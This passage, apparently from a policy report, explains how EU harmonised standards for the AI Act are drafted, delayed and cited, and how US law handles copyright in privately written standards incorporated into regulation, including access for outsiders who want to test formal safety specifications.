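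1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request. It sent the one for AI, known as M/593, to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025. The request covers ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.
2. A joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join by applying to the standards body of their own country.
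3. Each draft goes to public enquiry, and anyone can comment through a national standards body.
4. The national members of CEN and CENELEC hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard reflects the Act and the request.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clauses cover which legal requirement, and the presumption of conformity starts.

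The European Parliament or a member state can still object after citation. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

Commission officials attend the drafting meetings, but they have no vote and do not write the text. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in a February 2026 reply that seven officials attend, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law to the experts and warn them about wording that would later prevent the standard from being cited. The Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content if the procedure was correct and the standard matches the law. It can therefore reject the committee's text but not rewrite it.

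The Commission has already used this power to rule out the easy option of reusing ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It found that the standard's concept of risk and its goal differ from the Act's. International management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A bank whose lending model discriminates against some applicants may face little risk in that sense, as long as nobody notices. The Act addresses the risk to the applicants, so JTC 21 had to write a new standard.

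### Why companies follow a voluntary standard

That new standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was the first to complete the route. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law-firm briefing, providers who apply it are presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system.

The presumption reverses the burden of proof. If an authority doubts how the maker of a hiring tool manages quality, a maker that designed its own system has to show that the system is good enough, but if the maker followed EN 18286, the authority has to show that following the standard was not enough. Customers are also likely to ask for the standard by name, because they can't easily judge a home-made alternative.

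The enquiry draft of the standard, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), allows a provider to use cited standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution for each essential requirement. The draft's example is a fall-detector maker that develops its own method from a detailed risk assessment. A large company might do that where it has unusual expertise, but a small one will probably buy the standard.

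In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. The judges relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, which is why the Commission now emphasises how closely it monitors JTC 21.

The presumption covers only the requirements that a standard addresses. A provider whose quality management system fully complies with EN 18286 still gets no presumption that its hiring tool is accurate or that the tool's remaining risks are acceptable. Other standards cover those questions, and the most important is the one on risk management.

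### How far the text is from a formal specification

The 71-page draft on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The quotation is from the draft's scope, as reproduced in *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry from iTeh Standards, a company that sells standards. The wording closely follows ISO 14971, which medical device makers already use, so a manufacturer of infusion pumps, for example, is used to setting its own acceptable risk levels and defending them.

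Much of the draft's structure could become a formula. It has clauses on identifying hazards, estimating risks, setting criteria and evaluating the risk that remains after controls. Put together, they amount to something like this:

for every hazard h in H, r(h) ≤ k(h).

The condition is that r(h) ≤ k(h) for every hazard h in H, where H is the list of hazards, r(h) is the remaining risk from h, and k(h) is the highest risk the provider accepts from it. A computer could check this in a second, but the provider compiles H, estimates r and chooses k. The committee supplies little more than the form of the condition and rules about how the provider should reach its choices.

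In an example with invented numbers, two providers each offer a tool that sorts job applications. One decides that its tool may wrongly reject at most 1 in 1,000 qualified disabled applicants because of their disability, and the other decides on 1 in 50. If 200,000 qualified disabled people apply through each tool, the first limit allows 200 wrongful rejections and the second allows 4,000. An authority might well consider 1 in 50 unreasonable, but it would have to argue that from the Act or from the quality of the provider's reasoning, because the draft contains no numerical limit that the provider has exceeded.

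The definitions leave similar gaps. CEN's quality management draft, borrowing from the risk management text, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A note adds that severity need not be a number. For fundamental rights, severity depends on the nature and strength of the harm, whether it can be remedied, how many people it affects, and whether they include children or others at special risk. The draft assigns no weights to these factors. Suppose one fault delays 5,000 applications by a week, and another permanently shuts three people out of their profession. Two careful assessors could both follow the definition and still disagree about which harm is more severe.

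The operative clauses are also prose. A typical one says that the provider "shall establish, maintain and continually improve" its quality management system. An auditor can check for documents, meetings and named responsibilities, and judge whether they work. To prove continual improvement, a verifier would need a measure of it, and the provider sets its own quality objectives.

Much of this is reasonable, because the same standard has to cover hiring tools, border checks and medical devices, and no single limit would suit them all. Standards for particular products could add numbers later. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes the risk management draft as clear and actionable, with methods for deciding whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk. That may be a fair description of a guide for managers, but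 proponents of guaranteed safe AI would need much more, because a verifier can't start until somebody has fixed H, r and k.

The Commission asks for more precision than this. Under its checklist for harmonised standards, agreed with CEN and CENELEC, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and show compliance objectively. Requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the AI drafts and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

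A quality management standard can hardly meet the last criterion on the checklist, since Article 17 regulates the company's own procedures. The risk management draft is harder to judge because it includes a clause on staff competence and its central test depends on a limit the provider chooses. The Commission will have to decide whether that leaves too much room for arbitrary choices or whether documenting the choice is enough.

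### Late standards and a postponed law

The legislature set dates for the duties on high-risk systems before anyone had written the standards. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The drafts soon fell behind schedule. According to iTeh Standards, the risk management draft was due to go to enquiry by 12 February 2025 but went on 7 May 2026, nearly 15 months late.

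In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). JTC 21 was to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the outcome of the enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish without a formal vote. Any comments from the enquiry would be held for the next version.

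Experts outside the small group had reason to object. Under the usual procedure, they could argue over a clause while its text was still open, and those who write the first complete version of a clause tend to settle most of it. The public also lost the chance to correct the standard that companies would use first. A comment exposing a serious flaw would change only a later edition, which would have no legal effect until the Commission cited it separately, because it cites standards by edition.

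CEN and CENELEC replied that the standards were urgently needed for the law, and that they had to balance delivering them on time against inclusiveness and consensus. They said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. They also said that the working groups would still see each draft, that the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and that the measure was temporary.

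The argument from urgency had some merit, because without standards every provider would have had to work out alone what "acceptable" and "appropriate" meant, and small companies would have suffered most. But the CEN and CENELEC boards were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, so even the shortened procedure would have missed the August 2026 deadline it was meant to meet.

Legislators then postponed the deadline. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, the same day the risk management draft went to enquiry. The Official Journal of the European Union published the resulting amendment as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026), the reasons given in the amendment are that standards, common specifications and other guidance arrived late and national authorities were slow to be set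 up, so keeping the original date risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| 2023 | Commission sends request M/593 |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the AI Act |
| February 2025 | Commission reviews all the drafts and finds gaps |
| October 2025 | Boards decide on a small drafting group |
| 7 May 2026 | Risk management draft goes to enquiry; legislators agree on postponement |
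| 12 July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC adopts EN 18286 on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | Postponement takes effect |
| 14 October 2026 | Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |
| 30 March 2027 | Forecast publication of the risk management standard |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for Annex I products |

The hiring tool's deadline thus moved back 16 months and the infusion pump's moved back 12. The committee can't amend the Act, but its delay postponed the Act's main duties because legislators had made them hard to meet without the committee's standards. Companies that preferred a later start had members on the committee, but nothing suggests that they slowed the work on purpose, and new standards on a contested subject often take years.

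CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first publication on 30 July 2026, three days after the postponement took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's citation to 14 October. EN 18286 did go through a formal vote, which closed in June. As of early December, it appears to be the only AI Act standard to have been cited.

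The others are at earlier stages. DIN, Germany's standards body, took public comments on the risk management draft until 11 November, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, transparency and human oversight, went out for comment this year, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) lists a draft on cybersecurity.

The new dates could leave providers of hiring tools only five months to adapt to the risk management standard. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the risk management standard appears on 30 March 2027 and takes equally long, the presumption will begin in early July. A difficult enquiry or a critical assessment by the Commission could use up most of the five months.

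### Who sits on the committee

No public list shows who the experts in JTC 21 work for. The committee's internal platform names each member and the national standards body that appointed them, but gives no other affiliation. A German engineer employed by an American software company would appear only as an expert from the German body.

Accounts of the committee's membership conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates business lobbying, says that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission says that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025.

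The questionnaire is weak evidence for balance. Its results are on the password-protected platform, and the Commission's summary does not give the response rate or a figure for each group. "Independents" may include consultants whose clients are AI companies, and Corporate Europe Observatory has asked for those clients to be made public. A headcount also shows little about influence, since an expert whose employer pays for full-time standards work can draft more than a volunteer can. The Commission admits that it holds no official statistics, so the lobbying group's claim is equally hard for an outsider to check.

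Some of the seats are easier to identify. Under EU law, four organisations receive public money to represent interests that businesses might neglect:

| Organisation | Interest | Average yearly EU grant, all standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
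| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group |

The figures come from the Commission's reply, and the money has to cover standards of every kind, not just those for AI. Other groups also take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. Such groups are considerably more involved here than they were in the UN committee on automated lane keeping, but the Commission's own evaluation found that they struggle with the length and cost of the procedures and with having to work through many national bodies.

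The Commission also defends a large role for industry, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialised knowledge and that companies are the main users of the result. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a reasonable objection to a ban, but it is much less persuasive against disclosure, since engineers can contribute just as much expertise when their employers are disclosed.

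### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory first asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission answered in August that the responsible department neither received the minutes directly nor held documents showing affiliations. Yet several of its officials had logins to the platform that stores the committee's papers. The Commission maintains that CEN and CENELEC hold those papers, even if Commission staff can open them.

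The group had meanwhile complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. In September 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry. Anjinho (2025) wrote to the Commission with a list of questions and said her staff would inspect documents.

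The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to be shared outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. Their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what, or whom the speaker works for, without consent, unless official minutes contain the information. These rules can help people speak freely and compromise, but they also prevent outsiders from tracing a clause to the company that proposed it. Outsiders could at least try to do that for the UN's cut-in formula.

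The legal dispute was over when a standard becomes law. In 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The Commission argued that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of members, because a draft has no legal effect before it is cited. It also said it must withhold these documents because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, called the open issues significant and noted that the Court had not ruled on documents from the drafting process.

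The Commission's reading of the judgment is plausible, but it gives the public a right to the text only when it is too late to influence it. The enquiry partly fills this gap, because anyone may comment on a draft at that stage. However, DIN, for example, sells copies of the risk management draft from €173.40, and the draft doesn't show who wanted which clause or why.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society. She still stressed that procedures for writing such influential texts should be transparent, and suggested ways the Commission could encourage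 more openness. Two days later, her office published the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman cleared the Commission but supported the lobbying group's main concern. The practical effect may be small, because she can't compel the Commission to act and her mandate doesn't extend to CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that hold the minutes.

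### Common specifications: the regulator's own text

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications instead of relying on JTC 21 if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do too little for fundamental rights. Providers that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity, while those that don't must justify that their own solution is at least equivalent.

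By the time it replied to the Ombudsman, the Commission was openly worried about the delays but still had no plans for common specifications. It said that it valued the consensus of industry and society that standards represent, and that any alternative had to be ready before the duties applied. Instead, it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider writing its own specifications only if it found the finished standards inadequate.

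Guidance is quicker to issue than common specifications, which are binding acts that the Commission can adopt only after it has the opinion of a committee of member states. A dozen officials were enough to review the drafts, but writing requirements for ten areas would take a larger staff with experience of building such systems. Guidance can also change as the technology changes.

The Commission's guidance gives providers less protection, however, because following it creates no presumption of conformity and a court may read the Act differently. The Commission controls the guidance it chose to use, but the guidance is not binding, and the committee still writes the text that has legal force.

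A formal specification written by the regulator would have clear advantages. The Commission would publish it free of charge, and the European Parliament could question the officials responsible for any number in it. But the drafters would have less technical knowledge and might write a rule that companies found impossible to apply. The Commission's power to replace a standard it considers too weak has some value even when unused, because JTC 21's members know about it.

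### Whether engineers should settle questions of rights

Product standards traditionally deal with physical hazards such as sharp edges and electric shocks, but the AI standards also cover non-discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights. The draft risk management standard has an annex on these rights, with a section on setting "risk acceptability criteria for fundamental rights interferences".

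The phrase combines two ways of thinking that are hard to reconcile. A court asks whether an interference with one person's right was lawful, necessary and proportionate, while a risk manager asks how often a harm happens across everyone who uses the system and how bad it is. A hiring tool could meet its provider's limit of 1 wrongful rejection in 1,000 and still unlawfully discriminate against that one applicant.

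Even the choice of measure can determine the result. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 qualified applicants without a disability and 120 of 1,000 qualified applicants with a disability.

| Possible rule | Result for this tool | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rates may differ by at most 3 percentage points | 2 points | Passes |
| The disabled group's rejection rate may be at most 10% higher | 20% higher | Fails |
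| The disabled group's acceptance rate must be at least 80% of the other group's | 98% | Passes |

All three rules are easy to write as formulas and easy to implement, but choosing among them means deciding what equal treatment requires. A legal paper commissioned by Corporate Europe Observatory argues that work of this kind must respect the rule-of-law principles in the EU's treaties and Charter, including transparency and the right to take part.

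The Commission answers that legislators have already made the basic choices in the Act, and that its assessment and the possibility of formal objections keep standards within those choices. Standards can also be defended on practical grounds, because equality law does not tell a developer what to measure before release, and a court may rule only years after the harm. A provider following a standard must at least write down a criterion that others can later challenge.

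That defence works best for a standard that sets out how to make a decision but leaves the decision itself to others. JTC 21 has mostly taken this course by leaving the levels of acceptable risk open. The provider, rather than a committee of engineers or a parliament, therefore first decides how much discrimination is tolerable, and an authority or a court may review that decision later.

The people affected have little say in this arrangement. The October 2025 draft on quality management describes how providers might consult them about their rights, but only as guidance in an annex. Under the draft's definition of verification, checking the controls on risks to rights "can include" consulting affected groups, among other activities. A provider could therefore set its limit for wrongful rejections without consulting any disabled applicants.

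## Access to privately written law in the United States

Private committees also write much of the technical detail in American law. The *Pro Codes Act of 2026*, a copyright bill in the U.S. Senate, reports that more than 23,000 sections of federal regulation incorporate technical standards by reference. To know exactly what those sections require, readers have to find the standard itself, and often buy it. American courts have disagreed since 1980 about whether other people may copy and share a standard once it has become law.

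### How a federal agency adopts a private standard

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, which standards bodies produce, instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. The White House repeats this preference in its Circular A-119, as the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) explains. The policy saves the government drafting costs and lets it use the work of engineers it doesn't employ.

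An agency that wants to make a standard binding follows a procedure in title 1, part 51 of the Code of Federal Regulations:

1. The agency proposes a rule that names the standard. In the preamble it summarises the standard and explains how interested people can get it, or what the agency did to make it available.
2. The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal rules, checks the preamble and returns the document if this information is missing.
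3. The public comments on the proposal.
4. The agency asks the Director of the Federal Register to approve the incorporation, and the standard becomes binding with the final rule.

By statute, the Director of the Federal Register may approve only a text that is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" (quoted in Bremer 2013). Petitioners asked the Office of the Federal Register to define "reasonably available". The resulting revision, *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), left the phrase undefined and instead required agencies to explain in the preamble how a text is reasonably available.

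A standard can therefore pass the test even if it costs money. This weakens notice and comment, because a free summary may leave out the numbers people would want to object to. An agency could fairly summarise the pump rule as "limits the volume delivered over time" without mentioning X or T.

Federal incorporation is also static. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the Director's approval covers one edition and no future revisions.

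### Old editions in force

State and local governments follow their own procedures, but they also often adopt a specific edition. Philadelphia's building code adopts the 2018 International Building Code, a model code from a private body, the International Code Council. The model code refers to standards by ASTM International, a non-profit standards body. In April 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered ten of those standards, all on steel and aluminium, in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). ASTM had, according to the opinion, updated nine of the ten since the 2018 code incorporated them, but Philadelphia's law still referred to the old versions.

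One standard, A252, covers steel pipes that builders drive into the ground as foundations. The wall of a pipe may be at most 12.5% thinner than its nominal thickness, so

t ≥ 0.875 × t_nominal.

A pipe sold as 10 mm thick must measure at least 8.75 mm. Suppose, hypothetically, that ASTM found that such pipes fail and cut the tolerance to 10%, raising the minimum to 9 mm. The International Code Council would have to cite the new edition in its model code, and Philadelphia would then have to adopt that code. Until both had acted, a builder could lawfully install pipes that ASTM considered too thin.

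### The objection to automatic updates

Philadelphia could avoid the delay through dynamic incorporation, by requiring pipes to meet "A252, as amended".

The objection is that ASTM's committee would then be making the city's law. Voters couldn't remove the committee for setting a dangerous limit, as they can a council. Nor could commenters object to a limit that the committee hadn't written yet. A body that depends on selling standards would also have a conflict of interest, because it would earn money each time it changed the law and everyone bound by the old edition needed the new one.

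Medical billing comes close to this arrangement in practice. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes a set of medical procedure codes, and federal rules generally require doctors to use them when they bill the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. The AMA issues a new edition every year. It added or revised 288 codes for 2026, and the 2027 manual costs $137.89. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Over Medical Billing Codes Could Reshape Health Care Price Transparency*, a patients' group has asked a federal court in Illinois to declare that the AMA has no copyright in the codes, arguing partly that the AMA exercises lawmaking authority when it issues them. The suit is pending.

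An agency could weaken the objection by keeping a veto, so that each new edition took effect after, say, 90 days unless the agency blocked it. That would suit AI, where a specification might need correcting every few months. But an agency without the staff to read each edition would seldom use its veto, and the committee would in effect be making the law.

### When a private text becomes law

Copyright normally covers a technical standard because it is an original text written by a private body. Courts have allowed others to copy standards incorporated into law on two grounds. Some have held that the text loses its copyright when it becomes law, so anyone may use it for any purpose. Others have kept the copyright but allowed the copying as fair use, a defence that weighs the copier's purpose against the harm to the owner. A fair use ruling protects only the kind of copying that the court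 examined.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took the broader approach in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002). Two Texas towns had adopted a private body's model building code, and Peter Veeck posted it on his non-commercial website. The court ruled for him, with six judges dissenting. It reasoned that nobody can hold copyright in the law, and that the code's wording had become a fact about what the law was, which nobody could state accurately in other words. In 2024 the court relied on *Veeck* to let a Texas publisher copy a Canadian electrical code that Canadian law incorporates.

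Two other appeals courts had already ruled the other way, so a citizen's right to post a binding standard depended partly on where the case was heard. In 1994 the Second Circuit held that a guide to used-car values did not lose its copyright merely because states used it to set minimum insurance payouts. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit upheld the American Medical Association's copyright in its billing codes, noting that standards bodies warned they could not continue without such protection.

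The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), but the case concerned notes to Georgia's official legal code, not a private standard. Georgia had hired the publisher LexisNexis to write the notes, with the copyright going to the state. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that puts legal material online, posted the whole code with the notes. The Court held that, for copyright purposes, judges and legislators cannot be authors of what they write in their official work. Since LexisNexis had written the notes for an arm of the legislature, nobody held copyright in them.

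Both sides said the decision supported them. Public-access groups quoted its principle that "no one can own the law". Standards bodies replied that the rule depends on who the author is, and that no legislature had commissioned their standards. According to the Congressional Research Service, every later court to address the point has agreed with the standards bodies.

Who writes a safety specification directly affects access to it. If employees of a US federal agency write it as part of their job, nobody can hold US copyright in it. If the agency adopts the same formulas from a private committee, the committee may keep its copyright. This could matter for text such as the ACAS X revision, which a private committee published but an FAA-led team apparently drafted.

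Public.Resource.Org was also in a legal dispute with ASTM and other standards bodies, which had sued it in 2013 for posting thousands of standards. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2018), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not decide whether the Constitution allows anyone to own binding text. It noted that some incorporated standards define legal duties while others are only background references, and sent the case back to the trial court to examine fair use more closely. The trial court then found fair use for 184 of 217 standards, including every one that the law had adopted word for word. The D.C. Circuit affirmed this in 2023, at least for non-commercial copying. Public.Resource.Org kept the 184 online and agreed to take down 32 others.

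### UpCodes and the four fair-use factors

The UpCodes case tested whether the D.C. Circuit's reasoning extends to businesses. UpCodes runs a searchable website of building codes, which anyone with an account can read and copy for free. Paying users also get bookmarks, annotation and AI tools. In April 2024 the company began posting the ten ASTM standards without a licence. ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to take them down while the case continued. The trial judge refused in October 2024, and the Third Circuit upheld the refusal on 7 April 2026 because UpCodes was likely to win on fair use.

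The court found that three of the four statutory factors favoured UpCodes and that the fourth was "equivocal", though some accounts of the ruling give a different count. The U.S. Copyright Office's official summary, *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), matches the opinion.

The judges found that UpCodes copied the standards for a different purpose from ASTM's, which is to publish what engineers currently consider best practice. UpCodes shows what the law is, so it displays superseded editions where they are still binding, files them by jurisdiction and includes local amendments. It made little difference that UpCodes is a business, because users pay for its tools and not for the text.

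This was the most disputed finding. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications*, from a group that represents copyright owners, objects that UpCodes changed nothing and that the difference is only in framing and marketing. The court acknowledged that architects and engineers use both versions to comply with the law. In another case, in 2024, a federal trial court in California called UpCodes' copying of fire-safety standards at most "minimally transformative", and the parties settled before trial. Still, the Third Circuit's distinction rests on more than marketing, because a site meant only to compete with ASTM would have little reason to display nine outdated standards.

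**Nature of the work.** Copyright protects factual writing less strongly than fiction. Technical standards are factual, and the judges thought that adopting them into law weakened their protection further.

**Amount copied.** UpCodes copied all ten standards in full, which would normally count against it. But the building code requires steel pipe piles to meet the material requirements of A252 without identifying the clauses that contain them, so a builder needs the entire text. The court applied this reasoning to the appendices too, although ASTM labels them non-mandatory. A252 gives its 12.5% tolerance in the mandatory part, but the table of resulting thicknesses is in an appendix. The judges added that copying all of a standard would not be justified if a building code merely mentioned it.

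**Effect on the market.** ASTM gets about 70% of its revenue from selling standards, and a free copy can replace a paid one. But ASTM had not shown what share of those sales came from standards incorporated into law. It showed that a modest number of its subscribers, or people with the same email domains, had opened the free copies, but not that any had cancelled their subscriptions. Sales of the individual standards had already dropped when ASTM replaced them with newer editions. The court gave weight to the public benefit of free access to the law, but accepted that heavy losses could also harm the public by leaving ASTM unable to write new standards.

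The amount a standards body would lose from free access depends heavily on the share of its sales that comes from editions incorporated into law. If a body earns $100 million a year, $70 million of it from sales, and half the buyers of those editions switch to free copies, it loses $1.75 million if the editions make up 5% of sales and $21 million if they make up 60%. With the larger loss, it would probably have to draft less. These figures are invented, but the court had no real ones.

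The reasoning on market harm also depends on the law being out of date. The judges thought the loss might be limited because the industry "outpaces legislators", so the editions UpCodes copies are ones that few engineers want to buy. If the law kept up, UpCodes would be giving away the same edition that ASTM was selling, and the fourth fair-use factor might weigh against the copier. A legislature that adopted AI specifications quickly would improve safety but weaken an outsider's legal right to copy them.

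The ruling is preliminary, and ASTM can still present better evidence of harm. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the full court reheard the appeal or that ASTM asked the Supreme Court to take it.

### Whether sales have to pay for the drafting

Standards bodies mainly argue that they need the revenue from their standards. They pay for their committees by selling and licensing the finished text, so governments get the work without charging taxpayers. If anyone may post an incorporated standard, a body loses a product each time one of its standards becomes law, and it might respond by writing fewer standards or worse ones. Pauley told a House committee, on behalf of the National Fire Protection Association, that copyright sustains the funding that makes such standards possible.

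The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that defended Public.Resource.Org, disputes this. Thousands of volunteers and government employees write the codes, and according to EFF (2026) they neither need nor want copyright as an incentive. That is a good response to the claim that nobody would write standards without copyright, but it only partly answers the funding argument, because volunteers don't pay for the ballots, reviews and publication that a standards body still has to organise.

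One weakness in the standards bodies' position is that they often urge governments to adopt their texts, and adoption brings them customers who would otherwise have no need to buy. In *Veeck*, the Fifth Circuit rejected the idea that the towns had seized the code body's property, because the body had encouraged them to adopt its code.

The evidence doesn't show how much standards drafting would stop if copies were free. Neither the D.C. Circuit nor the Third Circuit found proof of serious losses, though both had limited evidence to consider. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for years before the D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling, so if free copies had caused sales to collapse, the plaintiffs should have been able to show some of the loss.

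The Congressional Research Service suggests that the government could pay a fixed royalty whenever it incorporates a standard, in return for free public use. Taxpayers would then bear a cost that now falls on buyers of standards. Another option is to let anyone post the text if they pay a royalty set by law. That would work for a company like UpCodes, but it could discourage a student who wants to publish one corrected formula.

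### Free reading under the Pro Codes bill

The Pro Codes bill is a compromise between paid access and free copying. Senators Coons, Cornyn, Hirono and Tillis introduced the current Senate version, S. 4145, on 19 March 2026. A standards body would keep its copyright after its standard is incorporated into law if it put the incorporated portions online for free within a reasonable time, with a searchable table of contents and index.

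The conditions are fairly light. The text only has to be "displayed for review" on an accessible public website. The body may require readers to open an account and accept terms of service, as long as it doesn't use their personal data without consent. It doesn't have to let them print, download or share the text. Anyone who accuses the body of breaking these conditions has to prove it.

The bill would override *Veeck*, but it doesn't mention fair use, so UpCodes could accept that ASTM's copyright is valid and still defend its copying as fair use. In *IBR And Fair Use*, published on Mondaq, lawyers who support the bill call this gap possibly fatal and want Congress to rule out the defence for copying standards that a standards body has posted free. They concede that doing so might raise constitutional questions. Congress can't remove the constitutional argument that due process and free speech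 entitle people to read and share the law.

Standards bodies are divided over the bill. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers told the House Judiciary Committee on 21 April that it would force private bodies to give their work away (ASME, 2026). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that the bill would turn a property right into a conditional licence. A body that earns most of its money from training or certification could post its standards at little cost, but one that relies on selling them, as ASTM does, has more to lose.

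A House committee approved an earlier version, but it failed on the floor in July 2024, short of the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure. Congress Docket's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the Senate bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill seems to have had no vote by early December 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

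### Why outsiders need to run a formal specification

Being able to read the text for free would be enough for many building rules, since a tenant who wants to know how thick a pipe must be only needs to see the number. But outsiders who can't load a formal specification into a verifier lose most of the benefit of having it.

Suppose a standards body means to limit an infusion pump to 10 ml in any 60 minutes, but its file applies the limit to each clock hour. A pump could then deliver 10 ml at 8:59 and another 10 ml at 9:01. The patient would receive 20 ml in two minutes, but the manufacturer could still prove that the pump complied, because it delivered only 10 ml in each clock hour.

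A tester could find this mistake by giving a verifier both the published rule and the sliding-window rule from the invented pump example, then asking for a delivery schedule that satisfies the published rule but breaks the other. The verifier would return something like the 8:59 case. A careful reader might notice the error in a one-line rule without a verifier, but reading could not have replaced the check of ACAS X, in which researchers compared its table with their safety test at billions of points.

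The tester needs permission to do several things that a read-only page can block:

- copy the specification into a verifier
- change a definition or parameter to see which results depend on it
- give the exact file to other researchers so that they can repeat the test
- publish the faulty clause beside a corrected one

Retyping the formulas from a screen is unreliable, and the website's terms might forbid it. One wrong sign would change the result, and the standards body could then blame the tester's copy. Even without typing errors, two teams can turn the same prose into different code, as happened with the perception time in the UN's first driver model.

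Paid access would be harder on outsiders than on developers, as it is with the aviation standards. A university group that wants to compare twenty specifications may not be able to afford them all, and a licence might stop it from publishing the files even if it paid. Developers would then be the most likely to test the specifications, though they benefit from lenient ones.

Fair use would probably help the tester, since the statute lists criticism and research among its examples. However, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), decided on 29 September, the Third Circuit rejected a fair-use defence from ROSS, which had used Westlaw's headnotes (editors' summaries of points of law) to train a competing AI search tool. According to the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the judges accepted that copying can be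 justified when necessary to reach functional code, but ROSS could have used the free judicial opinions and chose the headnotes because that was easier. A tester has a much stronger argument that copying is necessary, because a specification can't be checked without copying it. A company that copied the file to sell a rival specification would be in a position closer to ROSS's.

Copyright may not protect a very short formula, because there are only a few ways to write it. That would let anyone copy the pump rule, but the same reasoning is unlikely to apply to a specification with thousands of definitions.

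A tester who relies on fair use must prove the defence in court, perhaps after years of litigation, and ASTM's dispute with Public.Resource.Org lasted more than a decade. Fair use also gives nobody a right to the original machine-readable file, so a standards body could publish page images and withhold the code. If the law incorporates the specification but not the world model, the Pro Codes bill would not require the body to post the world model. A tester could then see the pump's volume limit but not the assumption about how much each motor step delivers.

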